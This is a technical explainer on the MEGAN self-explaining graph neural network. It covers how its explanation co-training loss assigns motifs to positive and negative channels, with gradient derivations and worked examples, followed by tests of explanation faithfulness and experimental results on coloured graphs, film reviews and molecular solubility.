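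### Settings in the papers and packages

The table lists the settings for four experiments from 2022, followed by the examples in the two packages. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The energy gap in the fourth row is a molecular property that matters for light-emitting materials in displays.

| Task or package | γ | β | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
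| Coloured graphs | 0, 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 512 | 250 |
| Solubility | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 512 | 250 |
| Movie reviews | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 50 | 100 |
| Energy gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 25 |
| Keras package, example | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | – | – |
| PyTorch package, example | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 64 | 150 |

The values of γ fall within a narrow range, and in 2023 Teufel and colleagues used 1.0 for solubility as well. The sparsity weight varies more. For the two molecular models in *Generating Graphs for a Reason*, the group used a separate validation set to choose the sparsity of the explanations.

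A value of γ is hard to interpret without knowing the multiplier. Doubling the multiplier doubles every regression target, and for a channel whose values start near zero, this makes the squared error about four times as large. The same γ then gives the explanation loss much more influence relative to the prediction loss.

Version 1.0.0 of the PyTorch package by Teufel and colleagues has four settings for explanations. `importance_factor` and `sparsity_factor` are the weights γ and β. `importance_mode` selects the form of the explanation loss and should match the type of prediction task. `importance_offset` is a threshold, set to 1.0 in the example, and higher values give sparser explanations according to the documentation. In kgcnn, raising the shift has the opposite effect on the channel of the correct class, which must mark more nodes to reach the same probability. The two settings probably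 work differently, so a value chosen for one package may not suit the other.

In kgcnn, γ and β both default to 0. A regression model trained with these defaults still produces two masks with every prediction, but neither mask has an assigned meaning.

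## How the loss decides which features a channel learns

For each graph, the explanation loss gives a channel one number to match but doesn't specify which nodes to mark. A target of 2 could come from one motif that lowers the value by 2 or from two motifs that each lower it by 1, and many other sets of nodes would produce the same channel sum. Only the targets of many graphs together can determine which nodes the channel marks, because the network applies the same weights to every graph. It therefore has to learn features whose counts in each graph come close to that graph's target.

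### The gradient on one node

Suppose graph b trains channel k, with channel sum S_b and target T_b. With squared error, the loss changes with the importance of node i at the rate

∂L_exp/∂v_ik = (1/B) · (S_b − T_b) · ∂S_b/∂v_ik = (S_b − T_b)/B

The last factor is 1, because raising one importance raises the sum by the same amount. The result does not depend on i, so the loss pushes the importance of every node in the graph equally, up if the channel sum is below its target and down if it is above.

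A single graph does little to determine which features a channel learns, as menthol shows. Suppose that early in training all eleven nodes have an importance of 0.25 in the positive channel, so the channel sum is 2.75. With a reference value of −3, a range of 17 and the default multiplier in kgcnn, the target is 0.59. The loss then pushes all eleven importances down equally, including that of the hydroxyl oxygen, which the positive channel should keep.

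Nodes separate because their importances are not free numbers. The network computes them from node embeddings, using weights θ that all graphs share. The gradient for these weights is

∂L_exp/∂θ = (1/B) · Σ_b (S_b − T_b) · Σ_i ∂v_ik/∂θ

where the outer sum runs over the graphs that train channel k. To see what this favours, suppose the network recognizes each motif m and gives its nodes the same total importance w_m wherever the motif occurs. If graph b contains n_bm copies of it, then S_b = Σ_m n_bm w_m, and

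∂L_exp/∂w_m = (1/B) · Σ_b n_bm · (S_b − T_b)

A motif gains importance when the channel sums of the graphs that contain it are, on balance, too low. Menthol lowers the importance of hydroxyl groups, but highly soluble molecules with several hydroxyl groups have large targets, and each copy of the group adds to those molecules' influence.

The prediction and sparsity losses act on the same importances. If the prediction loss is the mean squared error and the sparsity loss is an average over the batch, the full gradient is

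B · ∂L_total/∂v_ik = 2(ŷ_b − y_b) · (h_i · ∂F/∂h(k)) + γ · c_bk · (S_bk − T_b) + β

where c_bk is 1 if graph b trains channel k and 0 otherwise. Each loss contributes something different:

- The prediction loss distinguishes between nodes of the same graph, because its term contains the node embedding h_i. It still leaves open which channel should mark them.
- The explanation loss treats all nodes of a graph alike but distinguishes between channels, which ties each channel to its assigned meaning.
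- The sparsity loss pushes every importance down with the same strength, so a node stays in a mask only if another loss pushes back.

These rates apply to the importances, which the network can't adjust directly. A node's importance is p · t, where t is the sigmoid of a number z, so the importance changes with z at the rate p · t · (1 − t). With p at 0.5, this rate is 0.125 when t is 0.5 but only about 0.005 when t is 0.01. A node that a channel has almost dropped therefore regains importance slowly, which gives the early steps of training a lasting influence and helps explain why a bad start can leave motifs in the wrong channel.

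### An illustration with three graphs

The numbers in this example are invented. Every blue motif lowers a graph's value by 1, every red motif raises it by 1, and the reference value is 0. The scale of the importances is such that the target equals the distance from 0. The negative channel trains on three graphs:

| Graph | Blue motifs | Red motifs | Value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
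| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

If the total importance is w_blue for a blue motif and w_red for a red one, the squared errors add up to

(w_blue − 1)² + (2w_blue + w_red − 1)² + (2w_blue − 2)²

If the weights were free, w_blue = 1 and w_red = −1 would make all three errors zero. The negative channel would then contain both kinds of motif, distinguished by sign. The positive channel would contain the same motifs with the signs reversed, so the second mask would add no information to the first.

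Node importances cannot be negative, so w_red is at least 0. With w_red = 0, the derivative of the total error with respect to w_blue is 18w_blue − 14, which is zero at w_blue = 7/9. The channel sum for graph 2 is then 14/9, already above its target of 1. Any importance on the red motif would increase this error, so the best value of w_red is 0 and the negative channel marks only the blue motifs.

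The next table shows ordinary gradient descent from an empty mask, with a learning rate of 0.3 and all three graphs in one batch. The two importances are adjustable numbers that cannot go below zero.

| Step | w_blue | w_red | Channel sum for graph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.765 | 0 | 1.53 |

In the first step, both motifs gain importance because an empty mask sums to less than the target for every graph. Blue gains seven times as much as red because it occurs in all three graphs, and twice in the graph with the largest target. After that step, the sum for graph 2 exceeds its target, and the loss begins to reduce red's importance.

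The best importance for blue is below 1 because the channel cannot subtract the red motif in graph 2, and undercounting the blue motifs partly makes up for this. On graphs 1 and 3 alone, the best value would be 1. With the absolute error used in kgcnn's code, the best value for all three graphs is also 1, which fits graphs 1 and 3 perfectly and leaves an error of 1 on graph 2. Even when the data are perfectly additive, the channel sum only approximates the target for graphs with opposing evidence. The prediction network F does not have this limitation because it receives both channels.

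Both the choice of graphs and the ban on negative importances contribute to the result. If the same channel also trained on graphs 4, 5 and 6, which are the first three with red and blue exchanged, and its target were still the distance from 0, the best importance would be 4/7 for both colours. The mask would then show what moves the value away from 0 in either direction, much like the single mask for menthol. Restricting the channel to graphs below the reference value makes blue motifs more useful to it than red ones, and non-negativity prevents it from counting red motifs negatively. The network therefore needs no labels for the polarity of individual motifs.

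Choosing which examples train which part of a network also underlies concept whitening and gradient routing, two methods that work without a counting task.

### Keeping irrelevant nodes out of the mask

Every node in the example belonged to a motif. In the 2022 version of RbMotifs, the coloured-graph dataset from *MEGAN*, graphs have 10 to 40 nodes, and most of a graph may be random background. Suppose each of the six graphs also contains a grey node that doesn't affect the graph's value. On graphs 1 to 3, the best fit for the negative channel is now 1/2 for blue, 0 for red and 1/2 for grey. The grey node adds the same amount to every channel sum, like the constant term in a regression line, and lowers the total squared error from 0.56 to 0.50. With the explanation loss alone, the channel would therefore mark a node that has no influence on the value.

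The sparsity loss can prevent this, mainly through the graphs on the other side of the reference value. With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, a sparsity loss that applied only to graphs 1 to 3 would reduce the importance of grey from 0.5 to 0.4. But the loss also applies to graphs 4 to 6, where the negative channel has no target. The grey node occurs in all three of these graphs, whereas blue motifs occur only once, so using grey to reach the targets adds more to the sparsity loss than using blue. With all six graphs, the best importances are 0.71 for blue and 0 for grey. In this example, the importance of grey falls to 0 once β is more than about 4 per cent of γ.

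This calculation leaves out the prediction loss. In a trained network, that loss would help preserve the blue motifs, which F needs, but not the grey nodes if F did not use them.

In classification, every graph trains every channel, so the explanation loss itself compares graphs of a channel's class with other graphs. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a channel sum is the estimated probability p minus the label. Graphs of the channel's class therefore push its importances up with strength 1 − p, and other graphs push them down with strength p. With kgcnn's default shift, almost all the push on an empty channel is upward.

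### The assumption of correlated, additive evidence

In their 2024 paper, Teufel and Friederich acknowledge that co-training approximately assumes "global linearity of explanations". By this they mean that a structure needs a non-zero correlation with the target property across the data. To count as a negative explanation, for instance, it has to appear more often in graphs with relatively low values. They consider this reasonable for many real tasks but not for all graph properties. The argument from the loss to the assigned meaning has four premises:

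1. The explanation loss affects a channel only through the channel sum, which adds up the node importances.
2. The network gives a motif roughly the same importance wherever it occurs.
3. The difference between a graph's value and the reference value is roughly the sum of fixed contributions from its motifs.
4. Motifs that lower the value are more common in graphs with low values, and motifs that raise it are more common in graphs with high values.

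If all four premises hold, the best non-negative count for graphs below the reference value should include mainly motifs that lower the value. The first premise is true by construction. The second is an approximation, because message passing lets a motif's importance depend on its surroundings. The other two are claims about the data, and a network can predict accurately even where they are false.

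#### Additivity

The first premise assumes additivity in the channel sum, and the third assumes it in the data. RbMotifs satisfies the third premise by design. According to Teufel and colleagues, a graph's value is the sum of its motifs' values plus a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. Teufel and Friederich grouped a trained model's marked motifs and estimated each group's contribution to the predictions. They estimated −2 for the blue star, −1.1 for the blue three-node motif (whose true contribution is −1), and −3 for a separate group of graphs containing both.

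A chemical group's effect often depends on the rest of the molecule. Aromatic amines, which have a nitrogen group attached to an aromatic ring, can cause mutations after the body converts them into a reactive ion. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* points out that the stability of this ion depends on the whole ring system. An amine therefore has no fixed contribution to mutagenicity that can be added to the contributions of other groups.

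Message passing partly solves this problem, because the network can represent an amine on one kind of ring as a different motif from an amine on another. Contributions then only need to add up between these larger units. In a five-layer model, however, if two groups are more than ten bonds apart, no node's embedding contains information about both.

In an artificial example, two distant motifs give a graph the value −1 when exactly one of them is present, and +1 when both or neither are. If all four combinations are equally common, neither motif correlates with the value. The reference value is 0, so the negative channel trains on the graphs with one motif, and its loss is zero if each motif has a total importance of 1. The positive channel trains on the graphs with both motifs or neither. It can fit the graphs with both by giving the two motifs a combined importance of 1, but it can do nothing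 about the graphs with neither. Both channels can end up marking the same motifs, and neither mask shows that each motif's effect depends on whether the other is present.

This outcome differs from the one Teufel and Friederich describe, in which an uncorrelated structure would not be recognized as an explanation. It is closer to what they saw in a mutagenicity model, which treated haloalkenes (carbon chains with a double bond and a halogen such as chlorine) as evidence for both classes. They suspect this happened because the evidence does not add up linearly.

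#### Correlation

The fourth premise can fail even when every contribution is additive. Suppose a motif lowers the value by 1 but only occurs together with another that raises it by 2. With a reference value of 0 and no other motifs, every graph that contains the first motif has a value of +1. The explanation loss never trains the negative channel on these graphs, so it does not push the channel to mark the motif. The motif correlates positively with the value overall, although its own effect is negative.

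Correlation can also make a channel learn features that have no effect. In the three-graph example, suppose a green motif with no influence accompanies every blue one. The error then depends only on w_blue + w_green. The best total is 7/9, but neither the explanation loss nor the sparsity loss depends on how it is divided between the two colours. The prediction loss does not favour blue either, because counting green motifs predicts the value as well as counting blue ones.

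Teufel and colleagues probably found a case of this in text. They trained MEGAN to classify film reviews as positive or negative, treating each word as a node. In one review, the negative channel marked the opening sentence about "a couple of criminals" who move into a rich family's house, although the sentence only describes the plot. They tentatively attribute this to "criminals" often appearing alongside negative adjectives.

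Such ties may also make explanations less reproducible, since the starting weights can determine how the network divides importance between features that always occur together. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* reports that repeated training on the same data leads to similar but slightly different explanations, but it does not identify the cause, which may be something other than ties.

### How the reference value changes the explanation

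Changing the reference value changes the targets and can also change which graphs train each channel. The six graphs in the illustration have a mean value of 0. The next table shows the best importances for other reference values, calculated with squared error and without the grey nodes or the sparsity loss. An importance can exceed 1 here because it is the total for a motif with several nodes.

| Reference value | Graphs training the negative channel | Negative channel: blue | Negative channel: red | Positive channel: blue | Positive channel: red |
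|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| −0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |
| −1.5 | 3 | 0.25 | undetermined | 0 | 1.50 |
| −2.5 | none | undetermined | undetermined | 0.07 | 2.07 |

A blue motif lowers the value by 1 in every row, but its importance in the negative channel falls as the reference value falls. Changing the reference value from 0 to −0.5 doesn't change which graphs train each channel, so the difference in that row comes entirely from the targets. At −1.5, only graph 3 still trains the negative channel. It contains no red motif, so the explanation loss no longer keeps red out of that channel. At −2.5, the negative channel has no training graphs, and the positive channel gives blue motifs a small importance even though they lower the value.

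The polarity in the last row is wrong because the reference value differs from the value of a graph without motifs, which is 0 in this example. With a reference value of −2.5, such a graph has a target of 2.5 in the positive channel but contains nothing that raises its value. Every other target includes the same excess of 2.5, and the channel can only account for it by giving more importance to whatever the graphs contain. The third premise therefore also requires the reference value to be close to the value of a graph without relevant motifs. A reference value of 0 meets this condition for RbMotifs. For solubility, it is not clear what a molecule without relevant motifs would be, and the training mean may not be close to its value.

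Using the training mean also makes explanations depend on the rest of the dataset. If a chemist adds a few thousand poorly soluble compounds to the training data, the mean falls. Molecules whose solubility lies between the old and new means now train the positive channel instead of the negative one, and the targets of all other molecules change too. A model trained on the enlarged dataset could give menthol a different pair of masks even if it predicted the same solubility. To compare the masks of two such models, the chemist would have to use the same reference value, range and multiplier for both.

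## Testing whether a channel has its assigned meaning

Explanation co-training pushes each channel toward its assigned meaning but does not guarantee that the channel acquires it. Teufel and colleagues acknowledge this in *MEGAN* and conclude that researchers have to test the channels after training. They do this with Fidelity*, a score computed by removing one channel at a time and checking whether the prediction moves in the direction that the channel's assigned meaning implies.

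### Removing one channel at a time

The test needs K + 1 predictions for each graph. The first, ŷ, uses all channels. For each channel k, the researchers then set that channel's entries in the suppression mask to 0 and run the network again, which gives a prediction ŷ(k) without the channel. The prediction has changed by Δ_k = |ŷ − ŷ(k)|, and the score is

Fidelity* = (1/K) · Σ_k d_k · Δ_k

where d_k is +1 if the prediction moved in the expected direction and −1 if it did not. In regression, the prediction should rise without the negative channel and fall without the positive one. In classification, removing the channel for a class should lower the network's confidence in that class.

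Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a graph. The prediction rises to 1.7 without the negative channel and falls to −0.9 without the positive one. Both changes are in the expected direction, so the score is (1.2 + 1.4)/2 = 1.3. The table compares this model with one whose channels are swapped and one in which only the negative channel works as intended.

| Model | Without negative channel | Without positive channel | Negative channel's term | Positive channel's term | Fidelity* |
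|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels as assigned | 1.7 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 1.3 |
| Channels flipped | −0.9 | 1.7 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Positive channel wrong | 3.5 | 0.9 | +3.0 | −0.4 | 1.3 |

Fidelity* detects the flipped channels, but it gives the first and last models the same score. In the last model, the negative channel is right by 3.0, which hides the fact that the positive channel is wrong by 0.4. The reason is that the original prediction cancels out of the sum. The negative channel's term is ŷ(neg) − ŷ and the positive channel's term is ŷ − ŷ(pos), so

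Fidelity* = (ŷ(neg) − ŷ(pos))/2

With two channels, ŷ(neg) is the prediction from the positive channel alone, and ŷ(pos) is the prediction from the negative channel alone. A score above zero means only that the positive channel alone gives a higher prediction than the negative channel alone. Researchers should report each channel's term separately to find out whether each channel has its assigned meaning. An average over a dataset can also hide failures on individual graphs, so it helps to report how often each term is positive.

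### Removing a channel or removing nodes

Most fidelity scores remove the marked nodes from the input instead. Fidelity+, a common one, measures how much the prediction changes without them. Setting their features to zero, the usual method, would only turn nodes black in RbMotifs, where the features are red, green and blue values. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) replaces features with their training averages in one of its tests, but an average over many atoms doesn't describe a real atom. Changing a node's features also changes the messages it sends, which changes the embeddings of its unmarked neighbours.

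Fidelity* avoids these problems because it changes only the weights in the final sums. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) also masks embeddings inside the network to compute fidelity. However, the final network F then receives zeros in place of h(k). If F rarely received such input in training, its output may be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the channel.

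The effect of removing a channel can also depend on the other channel, because F is not linear. If the effects in the first row of the table added up, removing both channels would change the prediction to 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.3, but MEGAN might give a different value. One version of the model in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* avoids this problem because its output is an exact sum of separate terms, so removing a term removes only that term's contribution.

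All these scores are hard to interpret in regression, where the size of a change depends on the units of the target. A change of 0.8 is large for a probability, which can change by at most 1, but solubility has no such limit. For single masks, Teufel and colleagues therefore use relative fidelity, which is the Fidelity+ of the explanation minus the average Fidelity+ of ten random masks with the same sparsity. If removing the marked atoms changes a prediction by 1.2 and removing the same number of random atoms changes it by 0.5 on average, the relative fidelity is 0.7. Teufel and colleagues warn that these values are not comparable with Fidelity*.

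The comparison with random masks is hard for some self-explaining networks to pass. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in both the networks they tested and the faithfulness scores. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) summarizes one of their findings, that popular architectures seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

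### What the right direction leaves open

Fidelity* measures the net effect of a channel, so it can fail to detect a channel that mixes positive and negative evidence. In the version of the ethanol example where channel 1 carries everything, removing that channel changes the prediction from y_c + 1 to y_c. If channel 1 is the positive channel, the change is in the expected direction and the score is 0.5, even though the channel also marks the outer carbon, which lowers the prediction. Researchers could find this node by applying the suppression mask to one node at a time. Removing only the outer carbon from channel 1 raises the prediction to y_c + 3, while removing only the oxygen lowers it to y_c − 2.

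A channel can also mark irrelevant nodes without affecting the score. Azzolin and colleagues prove a similar result for edges, showing that Fidelity+ and two related scores do not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. If a mask already includes every edge that matters, adding irrelevant ones does not change the prediction after the marked edges are removed. They propose deleting a fixed number of marked edges instead, so that a mask with many irrelevant edges often loses only those. They tested this on GSAT, a self-explaining network, by enlarging its explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent. The new score fell from 54 to 34, while one of the older scores rose from 18 to 21.

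Removing a single node can have the right effect even if that node is not the cause. In the task of comparing red and blue nodes, a classifier could encode its answer in an irrelevant green node. MEGAN could similarly mark only a green node in the negative channel, giving it more importance the more blue motifs are nearby, and F could lower the prediction accordingly. Removing the channel would then raise the prediction, as expected, but the mask would not show the blue motifs. The explanation loss would not prevent this if the targets were small enough for one node to reach.

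The green node can carry this information in two ways, through its importance and through its embedding. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, Azzolin and colleagues recommend four design features that limit such leaks from unmarked nodes:

- The predicting part receives the raw features of the marked nodes rather than embeddings that already contain information about other nodes.
- Unmarked nodes have an importance of exactly zero.
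- The final pooling step uses only the marked nodes.
- Messages travel only between neighbours.

MEGAN meets the last condition and partly meets the third, because its pooling step weights nodes by importance. It does not meet the first two, because it pools mixed embeddings and its sigmoid functions never reach exactly zero. Adding the missing properties can reduce accuracy. Exact zeros reduced GSAT's test accuracy on one dataset from 92 to 53 per cent, probably because they make gradient-based training harder. Raw features raised the faithfulness of another network, CIGA, by about a third on average across two datasets, but its accuracy fell on one of them.

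### Agreement with known explanations

In a synthetic dataset, researchers know which nodes determine the value (the motif), so they can compare the masks with those nodes directly. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif node has a higher importance than a randomly chosen node outside the motif, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every motif node has a higher importance than every other node, and random importances give 0.5 on average. For example, if a channel gives a motif's two nodes importances of 0.9 and 0.6 and gives three other nodes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the motif node has the higher importance in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

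Researchers test assigned meanings in RbMotifs by comparing the negative channel with the blue motifs and the positive channel with the red ones. If the channels are flipped, the AUC is low, because the negative channel ranks red nodes above blue ones. But the AUC depends only on the order of the importances. If the negative channel gives blue motif nodes an importance of 0.9, red ones 0.3 and all others 0, its AUC is still 1, even though red evidence has leaked into it.

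The larger problem is that real datasets rarely come with known explanations, as Bahi notes. Even where they exist, a mask that matches them is plausible but not necessarily faithful. In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain*, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to output masks close to human-defined explanations while relying on features the masks left out. A low AUC does not prove that a mask is unfaithful either, since the network may have learned to use another pattern that accompanies the motif.

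### Whether explanations help another network learn

A third kind of test measures whether explanations contain useful information about the task. In a simulatability study, researchers check whether people predict a model's outputs better after seeing its explanations. Such studies are expensive, so other researchers replaced the people with neural networks. *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Teufel, Torresi and Friederich, 2023) extended these artificial simulatability studies to graphs.

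Teufel and colleagues train two student networks with the same architecture, starting weights and training graphs. The reference student learns only from the target values, while the other also learns to reproduce the explanations. Neither student receives explanations at test time, so they cannot reveal the answer. They repeat the experiment 25 times, report the median difference in performance between the paired students, and use a paired t-test to check whether the difference is statistically significant.

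The experiments used MEGAN students for three tasks. In the coloured graphs, a red motif determined the class and a blue motif was irrelevant. The mutagenicity data contained only molecules for which a nitro group on a benzene ring fully determined the label.

| Task | Training graphs | Source of explanations | Median improvement | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | 100 | true motifs | 12 percentage points | yes |
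| Mutagenicity | 10 | true motif | 13 percentage points | yes |
| Mutagenicity | 10 | MEGAN | 12 percentage points | yes |
| Mutagenicity | 10 | GNNExplainer | 9 percentage points | yes |
| Mutagenicity | 10 | gradients | 7 percentage points | yes |
| Mutagenicity | 10 | random | 1 percentage point | no |
| Solubility | 300 | MEGAN | 0.23 in mean squared error | yes |
| Solubility | 300 | simple chemical rule | 0.03 in mean squared error | no |
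| Solubility | 300 | random | 0.00 in mean squared error | no |

The simple rule put all carbon atoms in the negative channel and all oxygen and nitrogen atoms in the positive one. MEGAN's masks helped the students much more, which suggests that they contained information beyond the rule. However, a MEGAN model produced these masks and MEGAN students learned from them, so the masks may have suited the students unusually well. Teufel and colleagues raise this concern and suggest comparing the masks with explanations from human experts.

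The benefit also depends on the set-up. On the coloured graphs, it disappeared with 500 training graphs, because both students then reached about 98 per cent accuracy. Replacing part of the explanations with random numbers reduced the benefit but did no harm, presumably because the students could not learn to reproduce noise. However, a student did significantly worse than the reference student when 80 per cent or more of its explanations were consistently wrong, marking the irrelevant blue motif.

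This test cannot detect flipped channels if the student trains without co-training, as the student for the coloured graphs did. The two channels are interchangeable to such a student, so swapping the masks in every explanation would not change the expected benefit. People do read the labels, however, and in a study with human participants that Teufel and colleagues review, Lai and colleagues found that showing the polarity of the evidence was essential.

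### What a faithful mask would have to satisfy

*Reconsidering Faithfulness* defines an explanation as strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary. It is strictly sufficient if no change to the unmarked part of the graph changes the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the marked part does. Practical scores are based on only some of the possible changes, and the choice of changes can reverse the ranking of two networks. On one benchmark, the network LECI had more sufficient explanations than GSAT when the changes included swapping in unmarked parts of other graphs, but GSAT's were more sufficient when the changes only deleted edges.

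The smallest subgraph that gives the right answer on its own may satisfy neither condition. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call this a minimal explanation in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* and show that several popular training objectives favour it. They compare it with a prime implicant explanation, a subgraph that gives the same answer on its own and when any other parts of the original graph are added, and that contains no smaller subgraph with this property.

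Two classifiers with different rules can have the same minimal explanations, so those explanations can't show which of the two rules a network uses. For example, one classifier checks whether a graph contains an edge, and another checks whether every node has a neighbour. Both answer "yes" for a triangle, and any single edge with its two nodes is a minimal explanation for either answer. A single edge is also a prime implicant explanation for the first classifier. For the second, a prime implicant explanation needs two edges that together reach all three nodes, because adding the third node without its edges changes the answer to "no".

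Azzolin and colleagues prove that minimal explanations are also prime implicants when a positive answer depends only on the presence of a motif. This result is useful for tasks like detecting a nitro group. Even then, an explanation can fail the necessity test. In the first triangle example, removing the marked edge leaves two other edges, so the answer is still "yes" and the explanation has a faithfulness of zero. To be fully faithful, it would have to mark every edge in the graph.

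These theorems concern classifiers, and additive regression is a more favourable case. If a graph has two blue motifs that each lower its value by 1, removing either one changes the value, so a mask that marks both can be necessary without covering the whole graph. The mask is sufficient only if changing the unmarked nodes does not change the prediction. In MEGAN, this means that those changes must not affect F through the masks or the embeddings of marked nodes.

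Checking every possible deletion of unmarked nodes is rarely feasible. If the two channels together mark three of menthol's eleven atoms, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to keep or delete the other eight. For a 40-node graph with seven marked nodes, there are about 8.6 billion. Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) therefore samples these reduced graphs and records the largest change in the output. In their benchmark, they altered each graph in 50 ways and rejected an explanation if any alteration changed the predicted class.

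They also applied EST to networks after ordinary training. On the graphs where the green and violet nodes are irrelevant, one network reached 98.9 per cent accuracy, but EST rejected 87 per cent of its explanations on average. On images of handwritten digits, GSAT marked the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4 per cent of its explanations. EST can wrongly reject a faithful mask if a reduced graph differs too much from the training data. It also does not detect irrelevant nodes in a mask that contains the relevant ones.

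A version of EST for MEGAN could treat a node as marked if either channel gives it high importance, and measure the change in the predicted value. This test could expose a mask that marks only the green node, which would pass Fidelity*. But swapping the two channels' labels would not change which nodes count as marked, so EST would give the same result for flipped channels as for correct ones. A trained model therefore needs a sufficiency test and, for each channel, a separate test of direction.

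## What the experiments on graphs, texts and molecules found

The most direct evidence for explanation co-training comes from a 2022 experiment by Teufel and colleagues. They trained the same network on the coloured graphs of RbMotifs with different values of γ, the weight of the explanation loss.

### Coloured graphs with and without the explanation loss

The 2022 dataset contains 5,000 random graphs whose nodes each have one of seven colours. A graph has at most two motifs, chosen from two blue ones that lower its value and two red ones that raise it. Teufel and colleagues trained a very small network (413 weights) 50 times for each value of γ, using a new split of the data into training and test graphs each time.

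The table shows medians over the 50 runs, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets. R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for. "Nodes marked" is the share of nodes with an importance above 0.5.

| γ | R² | Node AUC | Edge AUC | Nodes marked | Fidelity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.91) | 0.70 | 6% | 1.20 (−5.1 to 10.6) |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 (0.92 to 0.94) | 0.88 | 12% | 2.63 (1.93 to 3.33) |
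| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.95) | 0.92 | 10% | 2.64 (2.20 to 3.23) |

The wide spread of Fidelity* at γ = 0 is expected from the symmetry between the channels, since both arrangements are equally likely and have scores of opposite sign. About a quarter of these networks scored −5.1 or lower, so their channels worked clearly against their assigned meanings, and another quarter scored 10.6 or higher. The median of 1.20 is therefore a poor summary. With γ at only 0.1, the lower quartile was 1.93, so at least three quarters of the networks had the right directions on balance. Teufel and colleagues mention that channels still flipped in rare cases, which the quartiles don't show.

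The node AUC followed the same pattern. It was low for networks with flipped channels, but the upper quartile at γ = 0 was 0.91, close to the median of the co-trained networks, so some networks found the motifs and put them in the right channels by chance. This supports the view of Teufel and colleagues that the network can find the motifs without the explanation loss, which mainly determines which channel they go to.

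Co-training also made the channels' effects much smaller. The values in RbMotifs lie between −3 and 3, so a Fidelity* of 10.6 means that removing a channel changed the prediction by more than the range of the data. Either the two channels of such a network make large opposite contributions that cancel, or the prediction network F gives unreliable results when zeros replace a channel.

Even the co-trained scores look too high to measure what the motifs contribute. In later versions of the dataset, the four motifs contribute −2, −1, 1 and 2. If the same was true in 2022, a network that added two motifs' contributions exactly would have a Fidelity* of at most 2 on any graph, below the medians of 2.63 and 2.64. The scores are good evidence that the channels act in the right direction, but they overstate the size of the effect.

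The loss reduced accuracy only slightly. The median squared error rose from 0.21 at γ = 0 to 0.25 at γ = 1.0, and the quartile ranges overlapped. No network could have averaged an error below about 0.08, because every value in the dataset includes a random number.

### Comparison with single masks and with training on the true motifs

In 2023, Teufel and colleagues compared co-trained channels with other kinds of explanation on RbMotifs, with 25 runs for each. Some of the networks trained with explanation supervision, which means they learned to reproduce reference masks included in the training data. Here, those masks were the true motifs. The table gives the means.

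| Explanation | Masks | R² | Node AUC | Edge AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| MEGAN without explanation loss | 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MEGAN trained on true motifs | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MEGAN with co-training | 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MEGAN trained on true motifs | 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The co-trained channels came close to the supervised ones on nodes, although the co-trained networks never received a reference mask. The gap was wider on edges, probably because the explanation loss uses only node importances and trains the edge importances indirectly. Mean Fidelity* was almost the same, 2.06 with co-training and 2.11 with supervision, but Fidelity* varied more between co-trained networks (standard deviation 0.85, compared with 0.36 for supervised ones).

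The single masks had an easier task than the channels because they only had to mark every motif, while the channels also had to separate blue from red. The masks still scored lower unless the network was trained on the true motifs. When a graph contained two motifs with opposite effects, the single masks often marked only one of them. Part of the difference may come from the networks, since Gradients and GNNExplainer explained a separate network that predicted less accurately than MEGAN.

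The single-mask MEGAN also had no explanation loss, so these results alone don't show how much the second channel and the loss each contributed. In the 2022 experiment, the median node AUC without the explanation loss was 0.84 with one mask and 0.74 with two channels. Adding a second channel alone therefore reduced agreement with the assigned explanations, and agreement improved only when the loss was added as well.

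### What counts as evidence on real data

For real texts and molecules, Teufel and colleagues report accuracy and Fidelity* for entire test sets, but their claims about which words or chemical groups the channels mark are based on examples they selected. In 2023 they described the evidence from real data as "anecdotal". They also give no channel scores for real data at γ = 0, so these experiments can't show how much of the result is due to the explanation loss.

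The table gives medians for 2022 and means for 2023. For film reviews, the accuracy figure is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds.

| Task | Data | Runs | Accuracy | Fidelity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2022 | 2,000 reviews | 50 | F1 = 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Solubility, 2022 | about 8,000 molecules | 50 | R² = 0.91 | 7.15 |
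| Solubility, 2023 | about 10,000 molecules | 5 | R² = 0.93 | 2.50 |
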